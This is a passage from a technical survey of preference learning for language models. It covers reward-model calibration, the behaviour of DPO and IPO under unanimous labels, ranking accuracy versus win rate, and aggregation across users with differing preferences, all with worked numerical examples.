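| Middle | 60% | 80% | 70% | 0.587 | 0 |
| Late | 77% | 98% | 70% | 0.797 | 0.178 |

A model that gave every response a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.693. The late checkpoint has a higher loss, even though it ranks the annotator's choice first 70 per cent of the time. More than half of its loss comes from the 100 comparisons in the second group that it gets wrong. It gave the annotator's choice a probability of 1.5 per cent in each of them, which is a loss of 4.17 per comparison. The loss also fell between the early and middle checkpoints with no change in accuracy, so a falling loss is not evidence of better ranking either.

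### Expected calibration error

The last column measures probability calibration directly. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability. In each bin $B_m$, one compares the average stated probability, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, with the share of predictions that came true, $\mathrm{freq}(B_m)$. With $n$ predictions in total,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{freq}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

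For the late checkpoint, each group fills one bin, so the error is

$$0.5 \times |0.60 - 0.771| + 0.5 \times |0.80 - 0.985| = 0.178.$$

One label per pair is enough for this calculation, because each bin pools many different pairs.

Preference datasets usually list the winner first. If one counted only the probability that the listed winner wins, the observed win rate would be 100% in every bin, and the middle checkpoint would have an ECE of 0.40 although it is perfectly calibrated. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, avoids this error by counting every comparison in both directions.

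A low ECE does not make a model useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that binned measures can favour a predictor that ignores its input. If the model in the table gave 70 per cent to all its choices, its ECE would be zero, but its loss would be 0.611, no better than at the early checkpoint. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, is 0.20 for the middle checkpoint and 0.21 for the constant prediction, so it does separate the two. But it is harder to interpret by itself, because even a perfectly calibrated model usually has a Brier score above zero.

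Errors can also cancel within a bin. In the earlier example with preferences of 55, 55 and 95 per cent, the best single scores gave fitted preferences of 39, 71 and 79 per cent, each about 16 points off. With ten bins of equal width, the 71 and 79 per cent predictions share a bin. The first is too high and the second too low by the same amount, so the ECE is 0.05 instead of 0.16.

### Pairs that annotators labelled only one way

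Azar and colleagues, who proposed IPO, argued that DPO overfits when preferences are deterministic or nearly so. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), they claimed that DPO then fits the dataset at the expense of the KL penalty.

A way of splitting the DPO loss shows why. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, separate it into a term that depends on the labels and a regulariser that does not. For a single pair, the expected loss becomes

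$$C_\eta(u) = \log 2 \;-\; \big(\eta - \tfrac12\big)\,u \;+\; \log\cosh\frac{u}{2}.$$

The label term pushes the score difference $u$ up at a constant rate of $\eta - \tfrac12$. The regulariser pulls it back at a rate of $\tfrac12\tanh(u/2)$, which approaches one half as $u$ grows but never reaches it. When 90 per cent of annotators prefer $y$, the push is 0.4 and the two balance at $u = 2.20$, the log-odds of 0.9. When all annotators prefer $y$, the push is one half, which exceeds the pull at every finite $u$, so the score difference grows without limit.

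This happens at every value of $\beta$. Since $u$ is $\beta$ times the change in the log-ratio, an infinite $u$ sends the odds of the rejected response to zero, however heavily the developer meant to penalise such a change. With the squared loss, the pull is $2u$, which has no upper limit, so a balance always exists. For a unanimous pair, the balance is at $u = 1$, where the log-ratio has changed by $1/\beta$. IPO therefore multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ but by only 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, so $\beta$ still limits how far the policy moves.

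The objectives behind the two losses differ in the same way. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* writes IPO as maximising the average probability of winning a comparison, minus a KL penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF maximises the average log-odds of winning, also minus a KL penalty. If the probability of winning a comparison rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, it increases by only about 0.01, but the log-odds double from 4.6 to 9.2. Since the average probability cannot exceed 1, moving away from the reference policy can raise it by at most 1. With a penalty weight of $\tau$, the KL divergence of IPO's best policy from the reference is therefore at most $1/\tau$.

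That limit holds for the IPO objective but may not hold when a model is trained on a dataset. *Preference as Reward* objects that the IPO loss controls only the gap between two log-ratios. Both responses could each lose 99.9 per cent of their probability to text outside the dataset without changing the loss. The data nearly always leave most responses unconstrained, so the limit can fail for IPO too. Guo and colleagues attribute the same problem in DPO to computing the regulariser only over labelled responses.

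### One label, several epochs and the choice of beta

A pair with only one label is always unanimous in the data, and collecting more labels makes unanimity less common only gradually. If 75 per cent of annotators prefer $y$, three annotators chosen at random will all give the same label 44 per cent of the time, and five will do so 24 per cent of the time.

Repeated passes over the data make the model more confident in these labels without giving it new information about them. In the simple model of gradient descent used earlier, each step changes $u$ in proportion to $\sigma(-u)$. If the first epoch brings a pair to $u = 1$, a stated preference of 73 per cent, the third brings it to 88 per cent and the tenth to 96 per cent. These figures are the same whether 60 or 96 per cent of annotators would have chosen that response. Confidence keeps rising with further epochs, though by less each time.

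The value of $\beta$ also affects the preference probabilities implied by a DPO policy. At the exact minimiser for a population in which annotators disagree, $\beta$ would not affect $u$. But training seldom reaches that point, and the same change in a policy can then imply very different preferences depending on $\beta$. Suppose the log-ratio of two responses has moved by 20, which is not much for responses of several hundred tokens. The implied preference is 55 per cent with $\beta = 0.01$, 88 per cent with $\beta = 0.1$, and above 99.99 per cent with $\beta = 0.5$. It is therefore hard to interpret an implied preference from a DPO model without knowing $\beta$ and how long training lasted.

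### What a proper loss guarantees

The logistic loss is strictly proper, which means that no stated probability $q$ other than the true $\eta$ minimises it. It also gives a guarantee for models that come close. The Pinsker step in the earlier ranking bound shows that

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\eta - q| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12 \times \text{excess logistic risk}}.$$

Pooling pairs into bins cannot increase this error, so the right-hand side also bounds the ECE over the population. If the excess risk is 0.01, the ECE is at most 0.07. If all the pairs within each group in the table are alike, the late checkpoint has an excess risk of 0.21, so its ECE is at most 0.32. Its actual ECE is 0.18.

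The true preference probabilities minimise a proper loss over the population of comparisons, but not necessarily over the training set. When each training pair has only one label, the loss is lowest if the model predicts probabilities of 0 or 1 that match the labels, so using a proper loss does not prevent the model from memorising them.

The theorem in *DPO Unchained* guarantees less about probabilities than it may appear to. A loss on a two-way choice has two parts, one for when $y$ wins and one for when $y'$ wins. The theorem constructs a strictly proper loss in which the developer's chosen function is only one of these parts. DPO-style training instead uses that function for both labels and only reverses the sign of $u$. The two losses agree if the proper loss is symmetric, as it is for DPO, but they can differ otherwise.

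A fixed margin $\gamma$ shows the difference. When $y$ wins, the cost is $\log(1+e^{\gamma-u})$. If the sigmoid turns scores into probabilities, the matching cost when $y'$ wins is

$$e^{\gamma}\log\big(1+e^{u-\gamma}\big),$$

up to a constant, and with this pair of costs the minimiser is the true log-odds. Training with a margin uses $\log(1+e^{\gamma+u})$ instead, which produces the overconfidence described earlier.

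*DPO Unchained* instead accommodates SimPO's margin with a model of choice in which annotators may decline to choose. The 46 per cent of probability that SimPO's formula leaves unassigned when $\gamma = 1$ and the scores are equal then represents abstentions. This is coherent, but a dataset that records a winner for every comparison has no abstentions. The framework also excludes IPO's squared loss, because that loss does not keep falling as the preferred response's lead grows. Yet the preference probability can still be recovered from IPO's exact minimiser, so a loss's fit with the framework is a poor guide to whether its scores yield usable probabilities.

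### Measurements on reward models

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the calibration of reward models from the calibration of a language model's confidence in its own answers. If 80 per cent of annotators prefer a fluent but false answer to a clumsy true one, a reward model that gives the false answer an 80 per cent chance of being preferred is perfectly calibrated about preferences. That probability has no bearing on how confident the language model should be that the answer is true. The measurements below concern the calibration of reward models.

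*RewardUQ* trained reward models on about 62,000 UltraFeedback comparisons for one epoch and tested them on RewardBench. The base models were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including some that another group had already tuned as reward models. *RewardUQ* compared a Bayesian linear layer, two kinds of ensemble, and a DPO policy whose implicit reward was averaged over 20 random dropout masks, each switching off part of the network. The expected calibration error (ECE) was typically below 0.10, and DPO's implicit reward was about as well calibrated as the others. The small models mostly gave probabilities near 50 per cent and were slightly overconfident when they did not.

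These results are probably better than a developer would get without trying to improve calibration. *RewardUQ* first discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data, then chose from the rest, and averaging over an ensemble or over dropout masks tends to moderate extreme scores. For the DPO models, it tried $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and selected 0.01 for all six base models. A small $\beta$ keeps the predicted preferences moderate unless the policy changes a lot, so this choice may partly explain DPO's good result.

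Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, which offers four responses to each prompt and marks one as correct. They compared the probability a model implied that a response was best with how often such responses were correct. Models with a lower expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the two, tended to rank higher on the leaderboard, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest that a small error can ruin a response in those last two categories, which makes confidence a worse guide to correctness there.

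The paper's printed formula for this calculation divides each response's reward by the sum of all four rewards. It should exponentiate the rewards first, because only the differences between Bradley-Terry rewards have meaning. For two responses with rewards of 2 and 1, the printed formula gives the first a 67 per cent probability of being preferred, but adding 10 to both rewards changes this to 52 per cent. The correct figure is 73 per cent in both cases. The formula may be a misprint, but if the paper used it as printed, the reported errors are hard to interpret.

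The labels in both benchmarks also limit what the results can show about preferences, because they record which response is correct or was designed to be better, not a sample of annotators' opinions. A model that correctly predicts a 70 per cent preference will look underconfident if the benchmark contains only clear cases.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to output a probability distribution over quality ratings. Its RewardBench results before and after training, with ratings grouped into bad, normal and good, were as follows.

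| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B baseline | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Trained reward model | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Trained with the paper's additional tuning method | 90.9% | 5.2% |

The improvement is large, but accuracy rose at the same time. A model that is right more often can be more confident without being overconfident, so the table does not show how much of the fall in ECE came from better probability estimates rather than higher accuracy. The ratings also measure the quality of a response, not the share of annotators who prefer it to another.

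Another experiment by Thies and colleagues bears on the requirement that each response have a single score. They trained a separate classifier for each pair of items, using people's rankings of films and political parties, and these classifiers were the best calibrated on pairs. Calibration became poor when they converted the classifiers' probabilities into single scores, as one would expect if the pairwise probabilities did not fit the Bradley-Terry model.

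### Remedies

**Temperature scaling** is the simplest correction. It divides every score difference by a constant $T$, chosen to minimise the logistic loss on held-out comparisons. For the late checkpoint in the first table, the best value is $T = 3$, which lowers the loss from 0.797 to 0.587 and the ECE from 0.178 to zero. Accuracy stays at 70 per cent, because dividing by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of any difference. For a DPO model, this corrects only the preference probabilities computed from the policy and doesn't change how the policy generates responses.

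Temperature scaling divides every score by the same constant, so it can't correct errors that differ between pairs. The scores fitted to the 55-55-95 preferences already minimise the logistic loss among all ways of giving each response a single score, including rescaled versions of the fitted scores. The best temperature is therefore 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. Temperature scaling also can't fully undo a fixed margin, because the error the margin introduces differs between pairs. Inverting the formula for the margin's minimiser works better.

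Label smoothing acts during training and is the same method as conservative DPO. With an assumed error rate of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the model learns a preference of 90 per cent instead of 100 for a pair with unanimous labels. But it also learns 82 per cent when the true preference is 90, so smoothing makes preferences too weak when the model has enough data to estimate them well. Guo and colleagues let the developer give the regulariser more weight than the label term. On a single pair, a weight of 1.25 has the same effect as smoothing with $\epsilon = 0.1$.

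*Cal-DPO* (2024) uses "calibrated" in a related sense. It aims to put DPO's implicit rewards on the same scale as the true rewards. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, rewards that are correct in order and scale give correct preference probabilities.

An ensemble can represent disagreement that a single set of scores cannot. Thies and colleagues describe work by Halpern and colleagues, who train several reward models so that their combined prediction matches the distribution of annotators' choices. Twenty models that each give every response one score could reproduce the 55-55-95 preferences exactly if 11 of them ranked A first, 9 ranked it last, and 19 put B above C.

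### When the order is enough

An overconfident model works as well as a calibrated one for picking the best of several responses and for choosing the 100 least certain comparisons for another round of annotation, provided that it inflates all score differences by the same factor. Both tasks depend only on order, and this rescaling does not change which response scores highest or which score differences are closest to zero.

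When rewards from different models are added together, the size of each model's score differences can change which response has the higher total. Suppose response A scores 1 higher than response B on a helpfulness model and 1.5 lower on a safety model. B then has the higher total. If further training triples the helpfulness model's score differences, A has the higher total, although neither model ranks any pair differently.

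Deferring to people requires a threshold, and overconfidence can make that threshold ineffective. Suppose the model in the first table sends a comparison to a human whenever its stated probability is below 75 per cent. At the middle checkpoint, it sends every comparison in the first group, which contains 200 of its 300 errors. At the late checkpoint, its stated probabilities for both groups are above the threshold, so it sends none.

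Filtering training data carries a less obvious risk. A developer might discard comparisons as mislabelled when the model gives the recorded winner a probability below 10 per cent. Using the middle checkpoint, the developer would discard none. Using the late one, the developer would discard the 100 comparisons in the second group that went against its prediction. The remaining 400 would be unanimous, so a model trained on the filtered data could not learn that 20 per cent had disagreed.

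*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the reward of a single response is even harder to use as a probability. Only differences between rewards matter, so a safety filter that blocks responses with a reward below zero relies on an arbitrary zero point. The guide recommends adding a calibration layer that converts rewards into probabilities for such uses. Fitting that layer requires labels for the outcome in question, such as whether a response was safe, because comparisons between responses do not show how many of them were acceptable.

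## Does a lower preference loss give a better policy?

A DPO policy can rank every pair correctly and predict every preference probability accurately, yet still generate the worse response more often than the better one. Its score difference $u$ measures change from the reference policy, so how often it generates each response also depends on the reference policy's probabilities.

Suppose the reference policy writes the worse response $y'$ 100 times as often as the better response $y$, and training reduces this ratio to 10. At $\beta = 0.1$, $u$ rises from 0 to $0.1\log 10 \approx 0.23$, and the DPO loss on a comparison that $y$ wins falls from 0.693 to 0.585. The *relative* order is now right because the policy favours $y$ more than the reference policy did, but the *absolute* order is still wrong because the policy writes $y'$ ten times as often as $y$.

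More training may not fix this. To reverse a 100-to-1 ratio, $u$ must exceed $0.1\log 100 \approx 0.46$, and the exact DPO minimiser reaches that value only if more than 61 per cent of annotators prefer $y$. If 60 per cent prefer it, the minimiser multiplies the odds of $y$ over $y'$ by 58, but the policy still generates $y'$ 1.7 times as often as $y$ because the KL penalty outweighs the weak preference.

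Absolute order doesn't determine the quality of the output either. For example, a policy might give a good answer in 10,000 different wordings, each with a probability of 0.009 per cent, and a bad answer in a single wording with a probability of 10 per cent. The bad answer is about 1,100 times as probable as each good one, so every comparison between them is in the wrong absolute order, even though 90 per cent of the policy's answers are good.

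### How often trained models have the right absolute order

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested existing models trained with RLHF or DPO. On common preference datasets, most of these models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in fewer than 60 per cent of pairs.

They compared this with the accuracy that exact minimisation would achieve. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds of $y$ over $y'$ by $\big(\eta/(1-\eta)\big)^{1/\beta}$, where $\eta$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$, so one can compute its accuracy from the reference policy and these shares without training. The table gives results on the AlpacaFarm validation set, with the optimum's figures reported as medians over a range of $\beta$.

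| Model | Accuracy per token | Optimum | Accuracy on whole responses | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The accuracies on whole responses are worse than chance, partly because preferred responses are usually longer and every extra token lowers a response's probability. Dividing the log-probability by length removes most of this effect, but the models then do little better than chance.

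The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Developers may have trained these models on other comparisons, so part of the shortfall could be a failure to generalise. The optimum also depends on how one treats pairs with unanimous labels. The formula gives these pairs an infinite ratio, so Chen and colleagues replaced a share of 1 with a value slightly below it. If a small sample of annotators happened to agree, the resulting ratio overstates how far the policy should move.

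Their training runs avoid the problem of unfamiliar data. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked, on the training pairs, whether each model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. In the Pythia run, fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that started in the wrong order had changed to the right one by the point of lowest validation loss. The loss fell mainly because the gap between the two responses grew on pairs that were already in the right order.

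The reason is that the loss needed to reverse a pair depends on the reference policy. If the reference favours the wrong response by a log-ratio of $c$, the trained policy gives the right response the higher probability exactly when the loss on the comparison is below $\log(1 + e^{-\beta c})$. For the 100-to-1 pair, this threshold is 0.489. The log-ratio between whole responses is often much larger. Yang and colleagues found that the reference log-ratios of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a standard deviation of about 47 on a preference dataset built from UltraFeedback prompts. At $c = 47$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has to fall below 0.009, so the model must assign a probability above 99.1 per cent to the right response being preferred.

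Chen and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is badly suited to correcting the reference policy's ranking errors, which is fair if the aim is absolute order. But if 90 per cent of annotators prefer $y$ and the reference policy is wrong by 47, a policy that reversed the pair would overstate the preference. For such pairs, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective has low ranking accuracy, and only a larger departure from the reference would change that. Chen and colleagues don't themselves recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality.

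### Are DPO and RLHF equivalent only under a condition?

Yang and colleagues build a theorem on the same problem. In log form, the RLHF optimum satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y' \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} + \frac{r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')}{\beta}.$$

They argue that DPO's derivation implicitly assumes that the left side is positive whenever annotators prefer $y$. By their theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this is true for every pair in the data. Otherwise, they argue, RLHF balances reward against the KL penalty, while DPO optimises only for an advantage over the reference.

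The 100-to-1 pair violates the condition when 60 per cent of annotators prefer $y$, since the two terms on the right are $-4.61$ and $4.05$. DPO and RLHF still have the same optimum for this pair, which makes $y'$ 1.7 times as likely as $y$. The condition tests whether this shared optimum gives the preferred response the higher probability, not whether the two methods agree.

The "only if" half of the proof is wrong because it considers only the comparisons that $y$ won. Starting from the RLHF optimum, it raises $y$'s lead slightly and notes that the DPO loss on those comparisons falls. But $y'$ won 40 per cent of the comparisons, and the loss on those rises. At the true log-odds the two effects cancel. The proof also never uses the assumption that the condition is violated, so if the argument were valid, the methods would differ even when the condition holds. They do differ when the labels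 are unanimous, because the DPO loss then has no finite minimiser, but that happens with any reference policy.

A related claim is that weak gradients can trap DPO in the wrong absolute order, but this depends on the pair. A comparison's gradient weight is $\sigma(-u)$, which is one half at the start of training for any reference policy. When the 100-to-1 pair reaches the point of reversal, the weight is still 0.39. For a pair with $c = 47$, the weight at that point is 0.009, so progress is about 55 times slower than at the start.

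At $\beta = 0.1$, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5 per cent of pairs violated their condition. The average reward term, written here as $(r^* - r^{*\prime})/\beta$, was only 0.20. That implies an average reward difference of 0.02, or a 50.5 per cent preference, which suggests that the rewards were not on the log-odds scale. With 75 per cent preferences, the term would be 11, and the violation rate would fall to roughly 37 per cent if the reference log-ratios are close to normally distributed. That is still a large share, but differences in length may account for much of it. At an average log-probability of $-0.8$ per token, 59 extra tokens would produce a log-ratio of 47.

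### A constraint on absolute order

Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for making preferred responses more probable than rejected ones. After an approximation, this becomes DPO with a margin:

$$-\log\sigma(u - m), \qquad m = \gamma\Big(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\Big).$$

Yang and colleagues give a proof that a large enough $\gamma$ guarantees the right absolute order on every pair. The proof adds the whole margin to the log-odds, but the loss applies the same margin whichever response wins, so when annotators disagree the minimiser moves by much less than the margin. On the 100-to-1 pair with a 60 per cent preference, their rule gives a margin of about 0.055. This raises the minimising $u$ from 0.405 to only 0.417, while the right order needs 0.461. Reaching that value would take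 a margin of about 0.24.

The formula also cannot apply literally to whole responses. A 200-token response with an average log-probability of $-0.8$ per token has a probability of $e^{-160}$, so with $\gamma = 0.25$, the value used in the experiments, the margin would exceed $10^{69}$. Presumably the implementation used something else, such as average probabilities per token, which would give a margin of about 1.

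On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6 per cent, against 25.9 for SimPO and 25.1 for DPO. Its lead was larger on Arena-Hard, where it scored 32.6 per cent against 30.0 for SimPO and 28.9 for DPO. A further experiment deliberately made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from part of the dataset, then trained on the rest. The win rates are length-controlled, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

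| Share of data used to spoil the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO works better than DPO with a bad reference policy, but it is less clear whether this is because it restores the absolute order. Yang and colleagues also tested a direct fix, replacing every negative reference log-ratio with zero so that DPO's target never ranked the preferred response below the rejected one. With the ordinary reference policy, this scored 23.9 per cent, compared with 34.0 for CPO with the same judge. Removing the negative targets was evidently not enough, so CPO's margin must help in some other way.

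They also derive a version with a hard constraint, E-CPOC, but did not test it. Its margin depends on which response is labelled the winner, and is larger when the reference policy disfavours that response. This can let a minority preference prevail. For example, with a reference log-ratio of $-47$ and $\beta = 0.1$, minimising the E-CPOC loss raises $y$ relative to $y'$ even if only 40 per cent of annotators prefer $y$.

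### Both responses can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain when this happens. Let $g$ and $g'$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. To first order, one step of gradient descent changes the two log-probabilities by

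$$\Delta\log\pi(y \mid x) \approx C\,(\|g\|^2 - g\cdot g'), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y' \mid x) \approx C\,(g\cdot g' - \|g'\|^2),$$

where $C$ is positive. Each change involves the other response's gradient, which they call gradient entanglement. The difference between the log-probabilities always grows or stays level, because its change is $C\|g - g'\|^2$. The separate changes can have either sign.

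Suppose $\|g\|^2 = 4$, $\|g'\|^2 = 9$ and $g \cdot g' = 5$. The preferred response's log-probability falls by $C$ and the rejected one's by $4C$, so the loss improves even though both log-probabilities fall. If the norms were swapped, both would rise. Yuan and colleagues saw both patterns on a summarisation task, where the two log-probabilities tended to rise with Mistral 7B and to fall with Llama-3 8B. The rejected response often had the larger gradient, which favours a joint decline.

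In their analysis, the inner product is larger when the responses share more tokens, so pairs that differ by a small correction are the most affected. Extra weight on the preferred response helps, and the supervised term in SLiC and the penalty in DPOP both work this way. In the example, weighting the preferred response's gradient by 1.5 makes its log-probability rise by $C$ while the rejected one's falls by $1.5C$. Yuan and colleagues propose scaling both gradients to the same length, which ensures to first order that the preferred response doesn't lose probability and the rejected one doesn't gain any. They also propose restricting the loss to selected tokens.

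A fall in the preferred response's probability can be correct. If the reference policy gives A, B and C a third each, their true rewards are 1, 0 and 3, and $\beta = 1$, the RLHF optimum cuts A's probability from 33 to 11 per cent even though A beats B. The lost probability goes to C, which is better than both. But if DPO is trained only on comparisons of A with B, the data contain no information about C, and the lost probability could equally go to a bad response.

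For a worse case, suppose annotators prefer A to B, and either of them to C, 90 per cent of the time. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, and training changes these to 0.10, 0.02 and 0.88. With $\beta = 1$, the expected DPO loss on the pair A and B falls from 0.693 to 0.343, close to its minimum of 0.325. But the trained policy beats the reference policy only 32 per cent of the time.

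### Win rate as the target

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that this last number is the one that matters. They define a family of win rates,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_0}\big[h\big(\eta(x,y,y')\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is a fixed opponent and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. With $h(\eta) = \eta$ this is the ordinary win rate.

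They prove that only win rates satisfy two conditions. First, when the policy and its opponent each have only one possible response to a prompt, the score must increase with the probability that the policy's response is preferred. Second, the score of a mixture of policies, prompts or opponents must be the average of their individual scores, weighted by their shares of the mixture. The proof depends mainly on the second condition, which reduces every case to pairs of single responses. That condition also excludes measures of some properties a developer may reasonably care about, such as diversity, since a mixture of two repetitive policies is more diverse than either. The result is a good reason to report win rates, but developers may still have reason to report other measures too.

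For each training objective, Zhang and Ranganath then ask whether improving it always improves the win rate, and whether its best solution reaches the highest possible win rate as the KL penalty goes to zero.

| Objective | Every improvement raises the win rate | Optimum reaches the highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF under the Bradley-Terry model, without a penalty | yes | yes |
| DPO | no | yes, in the limit |
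| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses | no | no |

DPO's "yes" applies to the exact optimum and assumes that the policy class can express it. When the class is too limited, DPO can lower the average reward. RLHF's first "yes" also needs care, because $h$ is then the log-odds, and a policy with higher average log-odds can have a lower win rate. Suppose one policy always gives a response that beats the opponent 90 per cent of the time, while another splits evenly between a response that wins 99.99 per cent of the time and one that wins 10 per cent. The second policy has higher average log-odds (3.5 against 2.2) but wins 55 per cent of the time.

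A lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a better policy, partly because the dataset weights pairs by how often annotators compared them, not by how often the policy writes each response. Zhang and Ranganath show that even with fresh samples from the current policy, a policy with a lower DPO loss can have a lower win rate, because the log-likelihood of the preferences is not a win rate.

Supervised fine-tuning has a limit that one can calculate. Let $a(y)$ be the average probability that $y$ beats a response from the reference policy. Training on the winners of comparisons between the reference policy's own responses yields, for each prompt, a win rate against it of

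$$\tfrac12 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}\big[a(y)\big].$$

In the example with A, B and C, the win rate is 59 per cent, while always writing A would give 78 per cent. Even when annotators rank very many responses strictly and unanimously, the variance is only $\tfrac{1}{12}$ and the win rate is 67 per cent.

Experiments confirm that a lower DPO loss doesn't reliably give a better policy late in training. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 responses to training prompts at checkpoints from one epoch of DPO on Pythia 2.8B. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling, but win rate fell. Early stopping on held-out loss would have missed this decline. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate.

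Optimising the win rate directly did not reliably solve the problem in their own experiments. They trained Pythia 2.8B on two datasets, relabelled by a judge model that also scored the results. RLHF fell well short of the win rates that its exact optimum would reach. Replacing the learned reward model with the judge's own preference probabilities lowered the win rate further in all eight combinations of dataset and $\beta$. On HH-RLHF at $\beta = 0.1$, for instance, it fell from 69 to 50 per cent. A more accurate signal should not lower the win rate, so the difficulty probably lies in the optimisation. The judge also compared each response with one random response from the original model, which adds noise that the learned reward model avoids. Across all the direct methods, the final training loss predicted the win rate better than $\beta$, the choice of $h$ or the source of the preference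 probabilities did.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model's accuracy alone doesn't determine how well the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF goes. If the initial policy's responses all receive similar rewards, the objective is nearly flat, and both the learned reward and the true reward rise slowly.

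A small example shows the effect. Let a policy choose among three responses with a separate logit for each, starting from equal probabilities. Write $r_j$ for the reward model's score of response $j$ and $r^*_j$ for its true reward. Under gradient ascent, the true average reward initially rises at a rate of

$$\sum_j \pi_j^2\,(r_j - \bar r)(r^*_j - \bar r^*),$$

where the bars denote averages under the policy. With true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a model that scores the responses 0.02, 0.01 and 0 gets every pair right and gives a rate of 0.002. A model that scores them 2, 0 and 1 gets one pair in three wrong and gives a rate of 0.11, fifty times as fast.

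Rescaling the rewards would fix this example. It helps less when a reward model gives almost equal scores to the responses the policy usually produces and separates only those it rarely produces. Since which responses are common depends on the policy, the best reward model for one initial policy may be a poor one for another. Accuracy benchmarks that ignore the policy cannot detect this. However, the theorem concerns the speed of training, and with unlimited training the second model would still favour the worst response over the middle one.

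### When users want different things

Average win rates and pairwise majorities both count how many people prefer a response, not how much they gain from it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure what this can cost. In their model, each user $i$ has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(b\,(v_i(y) - v_i(y'))\big).$$

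Here $v_i$ is the user's utility, and $b$ sets how sharply choices respond to it. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over populations, of the highest attainable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method learns.

Suppose $b = 10$ and there are two possible responses, A and B. For 70 per cent of users, A has utility 0.1 and B has utility 0. For the other 30 per cent, A has utility 0 and B has utility 1. A wins 51 per cent of comparisons, so a predictor with the lowest possible ranking error ranks A first. But A's average utility is 0.07 and B's is 0.30, so a policy that always writes A gives users less than a quarter of the utility they would get from one that always writes B.

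No loss function can fix this, because a population in which everyone finds A better by 0.005 would produce the same 51 per cent, and there A is the right choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, with two or more types of user, no algorithm can learn the ranking by average reward from comparisons that don't identify the annotator.

Some methods nevertheless do worse than they have to, given the missing information. Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO with Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF), which seeks the policy that does best against its strongest opposing policy. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion much below $b/2$. The bounds below hold for large $b$, unlimited data, and policies that can represent any distribution over responses.

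| Method | Distortion with no limit on KL divergence | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | about $b/2$ | about $b/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about $b$, at most of order $b^2$ | at least exponential in $b$ |

Without a KL limit, RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda score. With a KL limit, its distortion can be unbounded for a fixed $b$ if the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently. These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower for a typical population. In the two-response example, NLHF also chooses A.

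Better data would help more than a better loss. If each user judged the same pairs many times, the Bradley-Terry fit would recover that user's utilities up to a constant, and a developer could average those utilities across users. But preference datasets usually contain only one judgement of each pair, often without a record of who made it.
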